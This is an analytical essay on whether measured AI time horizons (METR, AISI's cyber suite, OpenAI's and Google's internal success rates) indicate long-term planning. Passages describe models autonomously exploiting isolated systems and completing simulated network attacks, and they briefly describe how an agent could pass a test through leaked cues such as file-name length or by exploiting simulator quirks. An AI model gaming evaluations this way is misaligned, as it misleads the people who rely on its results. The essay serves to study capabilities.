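Exponential growth did not clearly slow in any field in the study. This is decent evidence that METR's doubling times are not peculiar to its choice of software tasks. It is weaker evidence about work in general, because METR could only include fields that already had a benchmark. As METR says, benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and researchers may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR also excluded from its main analysis any benchmark on which the time a task takes humans barely predicted success, so the method could not find a horizon in a field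 where task length does not matter. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in the study.

The short horizons on computer tasks are weak evidence about planning ability. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures it covers. In many cases the agent wrote out detailed, accurate steps and then clicked in the wrong place. The paper describes this as strong planning with weak execution. If that is right, it would be a mistake to conclude from a two-minute horizon that the agent could not plan. Inaccurate clicks may not fully explain the short horizons, however, because agents also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure as text.

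### Tasks that are long without being hard

METR did not report a time horizon for Video-MME because the relationship between video length and accuracy was too weak. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes.

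Long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR also tried measuring the length of only the relevant parts. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks which segments each question depends on. The model's success rate barely changed with the length of those segments. METR suspects that answering a question takes about the same number of steps however long the video is. Longer programming projects usually have more steps, and the model can fail at any of them.

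A job's price predicts success no better than its length does in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI's o1 was about as likely to succeed at expensive jobs as at cheap ones. This surprised METR because the jobs seemed to require skills similar to those in its own tasks.

An AI can quickly find a fact in a text that would take a person days to read. METR doesn't count such a search as a long task, for the same reason it excludes a thousand separate mathematics problems. In a new field, somebody has to check that the later steps of a task depend on the earlier ones before the horizon can be treated as comparable to the one in software.

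### Cybersecurity

Hacking is on Carlsmith's list, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures task length for it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a cybersecurity expert. In each task, the model must find and use a weakness in an isolated test system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

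The estimate applies to a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so the budget limits how long an agent can keep working. AISI keeps the budget low because the newest models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The fixed budget also lets AISI compare models released at different times. AISI says the resulting estimate understates what the models can do.

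In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The suite's tasks are also too short to measure them. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Because these models failed so few long tasks, their intervals are very wide at the upper end, as on METR's suite.

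AISI's human times are less reliable than METR's, since it has timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and uses estimates for the others. However, the growth rate before Mythos Preview doesn't depend much on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons, excluding Mythos Preview. The agreement is encouraging, but the two measures are not independent, because METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks and both organisations tested models from the same few companies.

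AISI's cyber ranges may be closer to a test of planning. The agent starts with access to a small company network that nobody is defending and works through a simulated attack on it. According to AISI, each range requires sustained planning and execution. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first range, which has 32 steps, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the second range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

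If all 32 steps must succeed, finishing 6 times in 10 requires an average success rate of about 98% per step, and finishing 3 times in 10 requires about 96%. These rates include any retries within a step, so the agents may still have made many mistakes. With budgets of up to 100 million tokens, they could recover well enough to get through a long sequence of dependent steps. AISI has only two ranges, too few to estimate a time horizon, and neither includes a defender who responds.

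### Why progress is fastest where answers are easy to check

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best where a program can check the answer, because a company can then score every attempt immediately and train on a huge scale. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.

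Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) connects this to the recent speed-up. It fits eight growth curves to each of four measures of AI ability and checks how well each curve predicts later results. The measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the WeirdML benchmark.

Progress sped up on the first three measures. The best fit for these was two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which produce a long chain of working before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fit well, so the exact rate is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately targeted and where answers are easy to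 check. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, even though its tasks also require working code and are scored automatically. Easy checking was therefore not enough to produce a speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect.

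The most plausible explanation is that companies can train on tasks that are easy to check, and progress follows the training. In that case, the horizons for software and cybersecurity may be poor evidence about abilities that companies can't train this way, including some on Carlsmith's list. The gap could narrow if companies find an easy way to grade other kinds of work, or if skills such as recovering from mistakes carry over from programming.

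### The fields that could bring power

Carlsmith's advanced capability condition covers tasks that bring significant power when done very well. For fields on his list that have no measure of task length, the closest evidence is usually a performance score.

Several measures partly cover research tasks. METR's suite includes machine learning research problems, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents complete 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours. In biology and chemistry, AISI compares models with people who hold doctorates or have similar experience. These experts average 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, and models have far surpassed them in biology. AISI adds that knowledge alone does not equal the support a good researcher can give in a laboratory. Calculating a time horizon for such question-and-answer tests would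 add little, since few of the questions require planning.

AI agents did much worse on a recent test of professional work outside software than METR's chart might suggest. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on a Turkish technology site, describes GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. GDPx covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, in realistic working environments. An agent doing a finance task, for example, must find what it needs among thousands of files. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12% of tasks, the most of the 20 models tested. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

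These scores are not horizons, and the test's eight-hour limit per task applies to the agents' running time. SemiAnalysis also says that safety filters, which make models refuse some requests, lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When it left out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, GPT-6 Astra came first. Such filters can't easily explain why every model scored zero in law, though strict marking could. Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks, so AI companies may already be able to buy training material for the fields where their models do worst.

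*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

| Source of power | Length measure | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Partial: machine learning problems and science questions | Agents complete nearly half of OpenAI's two- to four-hour research tasks, by OpenAI's estimate |
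| Engineering | Yes, for software | A 50% horizon of about a working week in November 2026, according to press reports |
| Hacking | Yes, at 80% success | Doubling every 4.7 months up to February 2026, with later models too strong for AISI's suite to measure |
| Persuasion | None in METR's study | In an experiment on planting beliefs, each added goal cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success by more than half |
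| Business strategy | None in METR's study | Only one model scored above zero on GDPx's finance tasks, according to Tamindir |
| Political and military strategy | None in METR's study | No close equivalent on GDPx, which leaves out government; every model scored zero in law |

The gaps in the table have practical causes, including the cost of timing people on long tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its baseliners, those hours would cost $160,000 to $320,000, so the post's estimate must be based on specialists who earn several times as much. Experienced negotiators or political strategists could well cost that much too.

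Persuasion may also be a poor fit for a length measure, whatever the budget. The time it takes to persuade somebody depends on the listener, and a skilled persuader might need less time for a hard case than a clumsy one needs for an easy case. A long conversation could contain many moves that build on each other or one argument repeated. The experiment on planting beliefs counts goals instead of minutes, so its results are a better guide to planning than conversation length would be, although they can't be placed on METR's chart.

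A long-running business simulation would be a more natural test of strategy. An agent might run a simulated shop for a year, ordering stock and setting prices each day, and be scored on the money left at the end. METR measures task length by the time a person would need, so if each day's decisions would take five minutes, the simulated year amounts to about 30 hours of human work. It would count as one 30-hour task only if the days depend on each other, for example because a bad order in March leaves too little cash to stock up for December. Otherwise it is 365 five-minute tasks.

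Even if the days depended on one another, the tester would need to choose how much profit counts as success, because tripling a shop's money takes much better planning than surviving the year. METR's method requires a pass mark, which in software is the baseliners' target score. In business, it could come from how experienced shopkeepers do in the same simulation, which again means paying people for about 30 hours each. The simulated customers and suppliers would also have to respond realistically, or the agent could do well by exploiting a quirk in the program.

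## Messy tasks and tasks that need judgment

A real shop has customers who react and money that can run out, and no program decides whether the shop did well. Software work has similar complications, most of which METR's tasks leave out. METR has tried to measure how much this matters, first by rating the messiness of its own tasks and later by having people judge agents' work.

### How METR's tasks differ from real work

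Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which the tasks in the 2025 study differ from real ones:

- A program scores every task. The agent has to hand in something a program can check, so tasks are less open-ended and call for fewer judgments about what would be valuable.
- No task involves working with or against other autonomous agents.
- Few tasks require the agent to make good use of a limited resource.
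- Few tasks punish a single mistake, partly because unforgiving tasks would have made it more expensive to time people.
- The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

The tasks also need much less background knowledge than a typical task in the middle of a larger project.

Some of these differences affect how much planning a task requires. An agent that can undo every mistake can complete a long task by trial and error. If mistakes are permanent, or if the agent can query a system only ten times, it has to work out the consequences of an action beforehand, which is much closer to planning as Carlsmith defines it. METR's suite has few tasks like that, so a long horizon could come from persistence and helpful error messages as well as from foresight.

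Kwa and colleagues saw agents working by trial and error. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file documenting a programming interface. Even the agents that succeeded usually guessed how the interface worked at first and opened the file only after an error. In another task, agents had to read a file in an unknown text encoding. The best models tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that would have identified it. These agents could revise their approach after a failure but did little to avoid failing. They ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may look things up sooner.

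Witkin quotes METR's list to support his claim that many of the tasks are "extremely unrealistic". He credits METR with admitting this, but he thinks readers risk making too much of even the 80% horizons. The list alone isn't enough to support his conclusion that the chart reveals almost nothing about AI's effect on knowledge work. It shows that the tasks are unlike real work, but the size of the resulting error has to be measured separately.

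Other writers describe the same problem as one of selection. Naam argues that researchers who need to score success or failure mechanically end up choosing clear-cut tasks, and Lee makes a similar point about most AI benchmarks in his article for Understanding AI. METR adds in its January note that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two, so its suite would rarely include a kind of work that seemed likely to remain beyond AI for a decade.

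### Rating tasks for messiness

To estimate the effect of these differences, Kwa and colleagues chose 16 features that make real work harder than benchmark tasks and seemed likely to affect an AI agent's performance. Two contractors and a researcher marked each feature as present or absent in the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

Some features are in the list above, such as a changing environment or an opponent who exploits mistakes. A task also gets a point if the agent would find it hard to tell whether its own actions caused an effect, such as when it is trying to speed up a computer system that sometimes slows down by itself. It gets another point if the written goal omits something that the user obviously wants and the scoring checks for. For example, an agent might train a language model that meets every stated accuracy target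 but takes a minute to produce each fragment of a word.

Suppose an agent has to speed up a shop's website. The site slows down at random for unrelated reasons, the number of visitors keeps changing, and the agent has no test that shows whether the site is fast enough. That task would have a messiness score of at least 3. METR's tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

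They then compared each task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length. Success was about 8.1% lower for each additional point of messiness, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

The paper defines the gap between actual and predicted success as a simple difference in one place and as a share of the predicted rate in another, so the 8.1% could mean either. One more messy feature would lower a 50% chance of success to about 42% if the figure is a difference, or to about 46% if it is a share. Each doubling of task length on METR's suite divides the odds of success by about 1.8, so the larger drop is equivalent to making the task 47% longer, and the smaller drop to making it 21% longer.

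Writing a research paper has about 6 to 12 more messy features than METR's average task. If every feature shortened an agent's horizon by the same factor, its horizon for writing papers would be between 9 and 90 times shorter than its horizon on METR's tasks, or between 3 and 10 times shorter on the milder interpretation. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach a given horizon on papers between six months and two years later than on METR's tasks. This estimate is rough at best, because METR had no tasks with messiness scores above 8 and several messy features together could shorten the horizon by more than their separate effects combined.

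The lag would stay the same size only if agents improved equally fast on messy and clean tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found that they did. On tasks under an hour long, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half of the suite, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

The comparison has several weaknesses:

- Messier tasks tended to be longer, so the suite had very few short tasks with high scores.
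- Equal gains in percentage points may not be equal progress. Going from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by nine, while going from 40% to 80% multiplies them by six.
- The researchers chose features that they expected to trouble the models of the time. Kwa and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate the effect of messiness, and that the adjustment may work less well for much older or newer models.
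- Every task had an automatic score, so the ratings can't show how quickly agents are improving at work that no program can mark.

People and AI agents may also find different things messy. Kwa and colleagues changed a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and stopped telling the agent which report contained the answer. The time people needed, which is METR's measure of task length, rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original task, o1 often searched for the phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without that phrase to search for, it searched more widely.

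### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

On a shared software project, a developer proposes a change to the code by submitting a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the main version. An automatic test can check whether the changed program gives the right results in certain cases. A maintainer also considers whether other people can understand the code and whether the change damages anything else. Researchers call the use of automatic tests algorithmic scoring, and they call a judgment like the maintainer's holistic scoring.

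In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used a simple form of holistic scoring to test GPT-4o, o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the internal issues they had used to compare METR's engineers with contractors. Maintainers scored each solution 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed small changes before merging, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, and 1 if they could merge it as it was. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models never completed it in 30 runs. The models were familiar with the tools but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase.

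Scores depend heavily on who does the scoring. Different maintainers' scores had correlations of 88% to 91%, while contractors' scores had correlations of only 50% to 60%. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score each solution. At that speed, scoring six runs on each of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged suite would take about 80 hours per model, and long tasks would surely take longer to score than these small issues.

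METR directly compared algorithmic and holistic scoring later in 2025, using one model and 18 tasks. Its own staff reviewed code that had passed the automatic tests, and they were not blind to whether a person or an AI had written it. METR (2026) improved on this in March with a larger study in which four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed the code. The tasks in the larger study were much smaller, with original human solutions that changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

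The 2026 study covered 95 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and solutions by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing who or what had written them. METR asked them to review as they normally would but to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

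Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

The table shows how far the models' scores on the automatic tests exceeded their scores from maintainers, and how much faster the test scores rose each year. Standard errors are in brackets.

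| Analysis | Average gap, in percentage points | Extra growth in test scores, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without the adjustment for human solutions | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that were the best when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Sphinx project only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| scikit-learn project only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |

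The gap is at least 18 points in every row, so the automatic tests clearly overstate how much of the agents' work maintainers would accept. The difference in growth is much less certain. The maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores for scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and METR treats the overall figure as only weak evidence that agents are improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard.

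The reasons for rejection matter for judging whether the agents planned badly. Maintainers rejected some solutions for poor code quality, such as verbosity or a style that didn't follow the project's conventions. In these cases, the agent had often found and repaired the fault. Other solutions failed to fix the original fault. Some broke unrelated code, which suggests that the agent failed to foresee the effects of its change. According to METR, the main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was from solutions that failed the tests to solutions with only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved the quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

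The agents had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the agents were incapable of satisfying maintainers. An agent may break a project's conventions because nobody told it about them, even if it could follow them. The study is therefore better evidence of how useful these agents were without supervision than of how well they could plan.

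Automatic tests can make the opposite mistake and reject good work. OpenAI notes that tests from real pull requests may be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. METR looked for this in its study by having maintainers review 31 AI solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 bug reports. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution for only one of the 27 reports. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as a whole "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

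### Newer models on harder and more open-ended work

The latest models in the maintainer study are from September 2025. For later models, AI Beat (2026) reports results from FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to be closer to a maintainer's standard for merging code. Its rate of accepting bad solutions is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, a harder relative of SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 50 hardest tasks, with 13.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. On a set of 150 easier tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%.

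These results show that strict marking remained a serious obstacle in 2026. They don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the marking, since the models might fail the hardest tasks even under ordinary tests. Comparing the scores with those in the maintainer study would not reveal a trend either, because the tasks are different.

METR has also tested agents on open-ended research, using the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes over 82 recorded improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models the March 2026 version and let each run spend up to $10,000 on computing and the agent itself.

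The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so $10,000 of human work would bring about 4%. It calls the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement the expenditure horizon, and the agents' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The human cost estimate is very uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

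A program scores this contest by timing the result, but automatic scoring does not guarantee that agents will do well. The hard part is choosing what to try now that volunteers have found the easier improvements. The two contributors said they had spent most of their own time on ideas that failed. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI agents' ideas could be added to the project, though many were not very original. He called one of GPT-5.5's optimisations clever.

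### METR's judgment tasks

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgment and relate to automating AI research. In one of them, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. The designer of an evaluation has to choose an ability worth measuring and foresee how an agent could get a good score without that ability. Suppose an agent writes a test of whether models can find errors in spreadsheets, but every spreadsheet with an error has a longer file name. A model could pass by comparing the lengths of the names. A program could confirm that the test runs, but someone has to notice that the file names give away the answers.

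Newsroom America and Faisal both report that METR found none of the AI-designed evaluations good enough to use. Both also say that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

These two findings could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A design could meet a minimum standard of quality and still be of no use to METR, for instance if METR already had a better test of the same ability. Neither account explains where METR set the bar or how it relates to usefulness. Faisal's headline claim that no model cleared the bar seems to conflict with the rating for Opus 5.5, so the safer reading is that the best designs were around the minimum standard and METR did not want to use any of them.

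In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task isolates judgment better than evaluation design does, because the model doesn't have to carry out a long project. For the same reason, it is poor evidence about planning. A model could be bad at recognising weak arguments and still be good at planning a software project.

METR had only a few tasks that need judgment, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended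 tasks, and said a fuller understanding would need much more work. OpenAI reported the same week that its models do worse on work its own employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

### A later arrival or a separate ability

One interpretation is that messiness shortens horizons by some fixed factor but leaves the doubling time unchanged. Another is that messy work requires a separate ability, which models don't acquire by training on tasks with checkable answers. The difference matters for forecasts because an error in the doubling time moves a projected date much further than an error in the horizon does.

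The evidence better supports the fixed-factor interpretation for moderately messy software tasks. Success rates rose by the same amount on METR's messier and cleaner tasks, and the maintainer study found a large gap in level but no reliable difference in growth. But the data end in 2025, and companies have since trained models much more heavily on work that a program can check. If that training helps mainly with clean tasks, the two trends could have diverged after the studies ended.

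For work that depends on judgment, the results rule out only the most extreme version of the separate-ability view, in which models don't improve at all. Models got better at designing evaluations within a year, and at the NanoGPT contest between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But "clearly below" and "borderline above" are ratings without units, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time to compare with the 3.6 months on METR's chart. The improvement also doesn't show that skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgment, because AI companies can improve judgment separately by paying experts to grade open-ended work and training on the grades, though this probably costs more.

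A better test would have the same experienced reviewers grade the work of successive models on the same tasks for several years. Human work would be mixed in, and the reviewers wouldn't know which was which. METR's maintainer study comes closest, but it covers only five models released over about 15 months.

A system with poor judgment could still meet Carlsmith's definition of planning, because an agent can choose actions for their expected results and carry them out in order while being a bad judge of which results are worth having. Its plans would be worse, and how much worse would depend on whether it could check its progress. A hacker can tell whether a stolen password works, but someone trying to gain political influence may wait years to find out whether an alliance was a mistake. If agents' judgment improves more slowly than their coding, METR's time horizons will be a better guide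 to the hacking on Carlsmith's list than to the political strategy.

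## Task length in agents' everyday work at AI companies

OpenAI and Google have started to publish how often AI agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them. This work has many features that METR leaves out of its tests. Requests can be vague, the code is large and unfamiliar to the agent, and often no program can check whether the result is good enough. The success rates are much lower than METR's horizons would suggest, but the companies measure task length and success differently from METR.

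### How OpenAI counts a success

In September 2026 OpenAI published success rates for January to July. An AI system, which OpenAI calls an agentic classifier, labels tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain. It groups the tasks by the estimated time a human would take, which it uses as a proxy for difficulty. Its chart omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

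Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training job keeps running out of memory. The agent proposes a change, the researcher restarts the job, and it finishes. OpenAI would count this as a success, and if a person would have needed three hours to find the fault, it would group the task with those of two to four hours. If the researcher had never restarted the job, nobody would know whether the change worked, and OpenAI would leave the task out.

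Unlike METR, OpenAI does not time people on the tasks, and its researchers decide what the agents attempt.

The September figures include successes in which a researcher stepped in to help. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one such intervention. The update that OpenAI published on 18 November gives the rate at which agents succeed on their own. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, adds that OpenAI also revised its method for the update, so a reader shouldn't join the two sets of figures into one trend. The November figures from OpenAI are:

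| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents improved more on the longer tasks. Their odds of success rose 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours.

### Differences between kinds of work

The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. The lowest and highest rates below come from OpenAI's summary, and two of the rates in between come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

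| Kind of task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI also gives success rates for broader categories of tasks between August and October. Agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

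Agents' odds of success are about 11 times higher for monitoring a training run than for writing code to run finished models. On METR's suite, each doubling of task length divides the odds by about 1.8, so a task would have to become about 17 times longer to lower an agent's odds that much. Length may still explain part of the difference if researchers tend to give agents short monitoring jobs and long coding jobs.

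The tasks at the two ends of the table probably also differ in how much planning they need. Someone monitoring a training run checks the same few numbers repeatedly, and one check seldom depends on the last. Code that serves a model to users has to work with many other parts of the system, so a programmer has to foresee how a change will affect them. This fits the view that agents do worse where steps depend on each other, but the coding tasks also demand more specialised knowledge, and the success rates can't separate the two effects.

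Agents at OpenAI do very little of the planning above the level of individual tasks. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by research phase and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. Plans take few words, so that share understates the importance of planning, but OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. TechRadar lists experiment planning and research judgment among the agents' weak points.

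The researchers' accounts of where ideas came from agree with this, with one exception. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that the researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the day of the November report, some who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

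None of this rules out planning in Carlsmith's sense, which allows an agent to pursue a goal that someone else chose.

### Google's chart

Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model in autumn 2026. According to Naam, the chart puts the 80% horizon for work inside the company at about nine minutes. It covers a single period, so it doesn't show whether or how fast the horizon was growing.

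Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it finds that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. FutureSearch (2026), which publishes forecasts about AI, notes that the separate model card lists Google's thresholds for automating and accelerating machine learning research as not reached. These findings are consistent with a short task horizon in everyday work, but they are all Google's judgments about its own model.

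In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review in his AI newsletter, Zvi praises the length of the safety report but complains that he often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He considers Argon a substantial advance for Google but still prefers the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's shorter horizon may therefore partly reflect a weaker model, and it may also reflect differences in how the two companies estimate human time.

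### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI is 16 minutes. This is higher than the company's own data imply, because he allows for vague or impossible requests and for errors in the tools that agents use. He finds that benchmarks would lead people to expect horizons 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. He adds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks by more than a factor of 100.

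Naam's benchmark figures are estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), not METR measurements. They use the rule that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The gaps imply 80% horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. The longest measured 80% horizon he cites is 4 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Company | 80% horizon at work | Benchmark-based estimate | Gap to the estimate | Gap to the 4 hours measured for Mythos Preview |
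|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 8.8 hours | 33 times | 15 times |
| Google | 9 minutes | 6.2 hours | 41 times | 27 times |

The last column compares models from different companies, so it is only a rough check, but a 15-fold gap remains at OpenAI when the comparison uses a measured horizon instead of an inferred one.

Naam also claims that the gap is widening. He finds that from June to October, the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicts.

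OpenAI's own index of its models' abilities can also be used to test the rule that Naam criticises. TechRadar reports that this index, which resembles Epoch AI's but includes some of OpenAI's own tests, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At that rate, with five points per doubling, the 80% horizon should have grown about 3.8-fold between March and October.

### What two points imply about growth

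A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates shows how much conclusions about growth depend on the success threshold. It uses METR's logistic formula and places each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours for tasks of two to four hours and 5.7 hours for tasks of four to eight. These two points are just enough to determine the formula's two parameters, the 50% horizon and the steepness.

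In March, the odds of success were 0.30 at 2.8 hours and 0.15 at 5.7 hours. They halved as the length doubled, which gives a steepness of 1. In October the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, which gives a steepness of only 0.66. The curves then imply these horizons:

| Success threshold | March | October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
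| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew somewhat more slowly than the one on METR's chart, which doubled every 3.6 months according to press reports. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Both rows come from the same four success rates, but the first can be cited to show rapid progress in real work and the second to show stagnation.

Each curve is based on only two points. The 80% row is less reliable than the 50% row because it extends each curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the shorter group, so small errors in the rates become large errors in the horizon. If the March rates had been 21% and 14% instead of 23% and 13%, the March 80% horizon would have been less than four minutes, and the 80% horizon would have more than quadrupled by October.

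A curve with the same steepness in both months also fits well. With METR's average steepness, it comes within two percentage points of all four success rates, and every horizon doubles about every 3.5 months. The 80% horizon would rise from about 7 minutes to 30. Naam's estimate counts against this fit, because he gets only 16 minutes for October even after adjusting the success rates upwards. He also used OpenAI's monthly series, so his finding of slow growth at 80% is based on more data than these two points, though the series covers only four months.

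In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the same arithmetic, the October curve gives an agent working alone about a 17% chance of completing a task of three working days. Such an intern is therefore plausible only with the human direction that OpenAI's definition includes.

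### Knowledge of the codebase

Real work could look harder partly because its length is measured by the time better-informed people take. METR bases its horizons on the time newcomers take, and in its test on its own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI describes its measure as the time "a human would take", which could mean someone new to the work or someone who already knows it.

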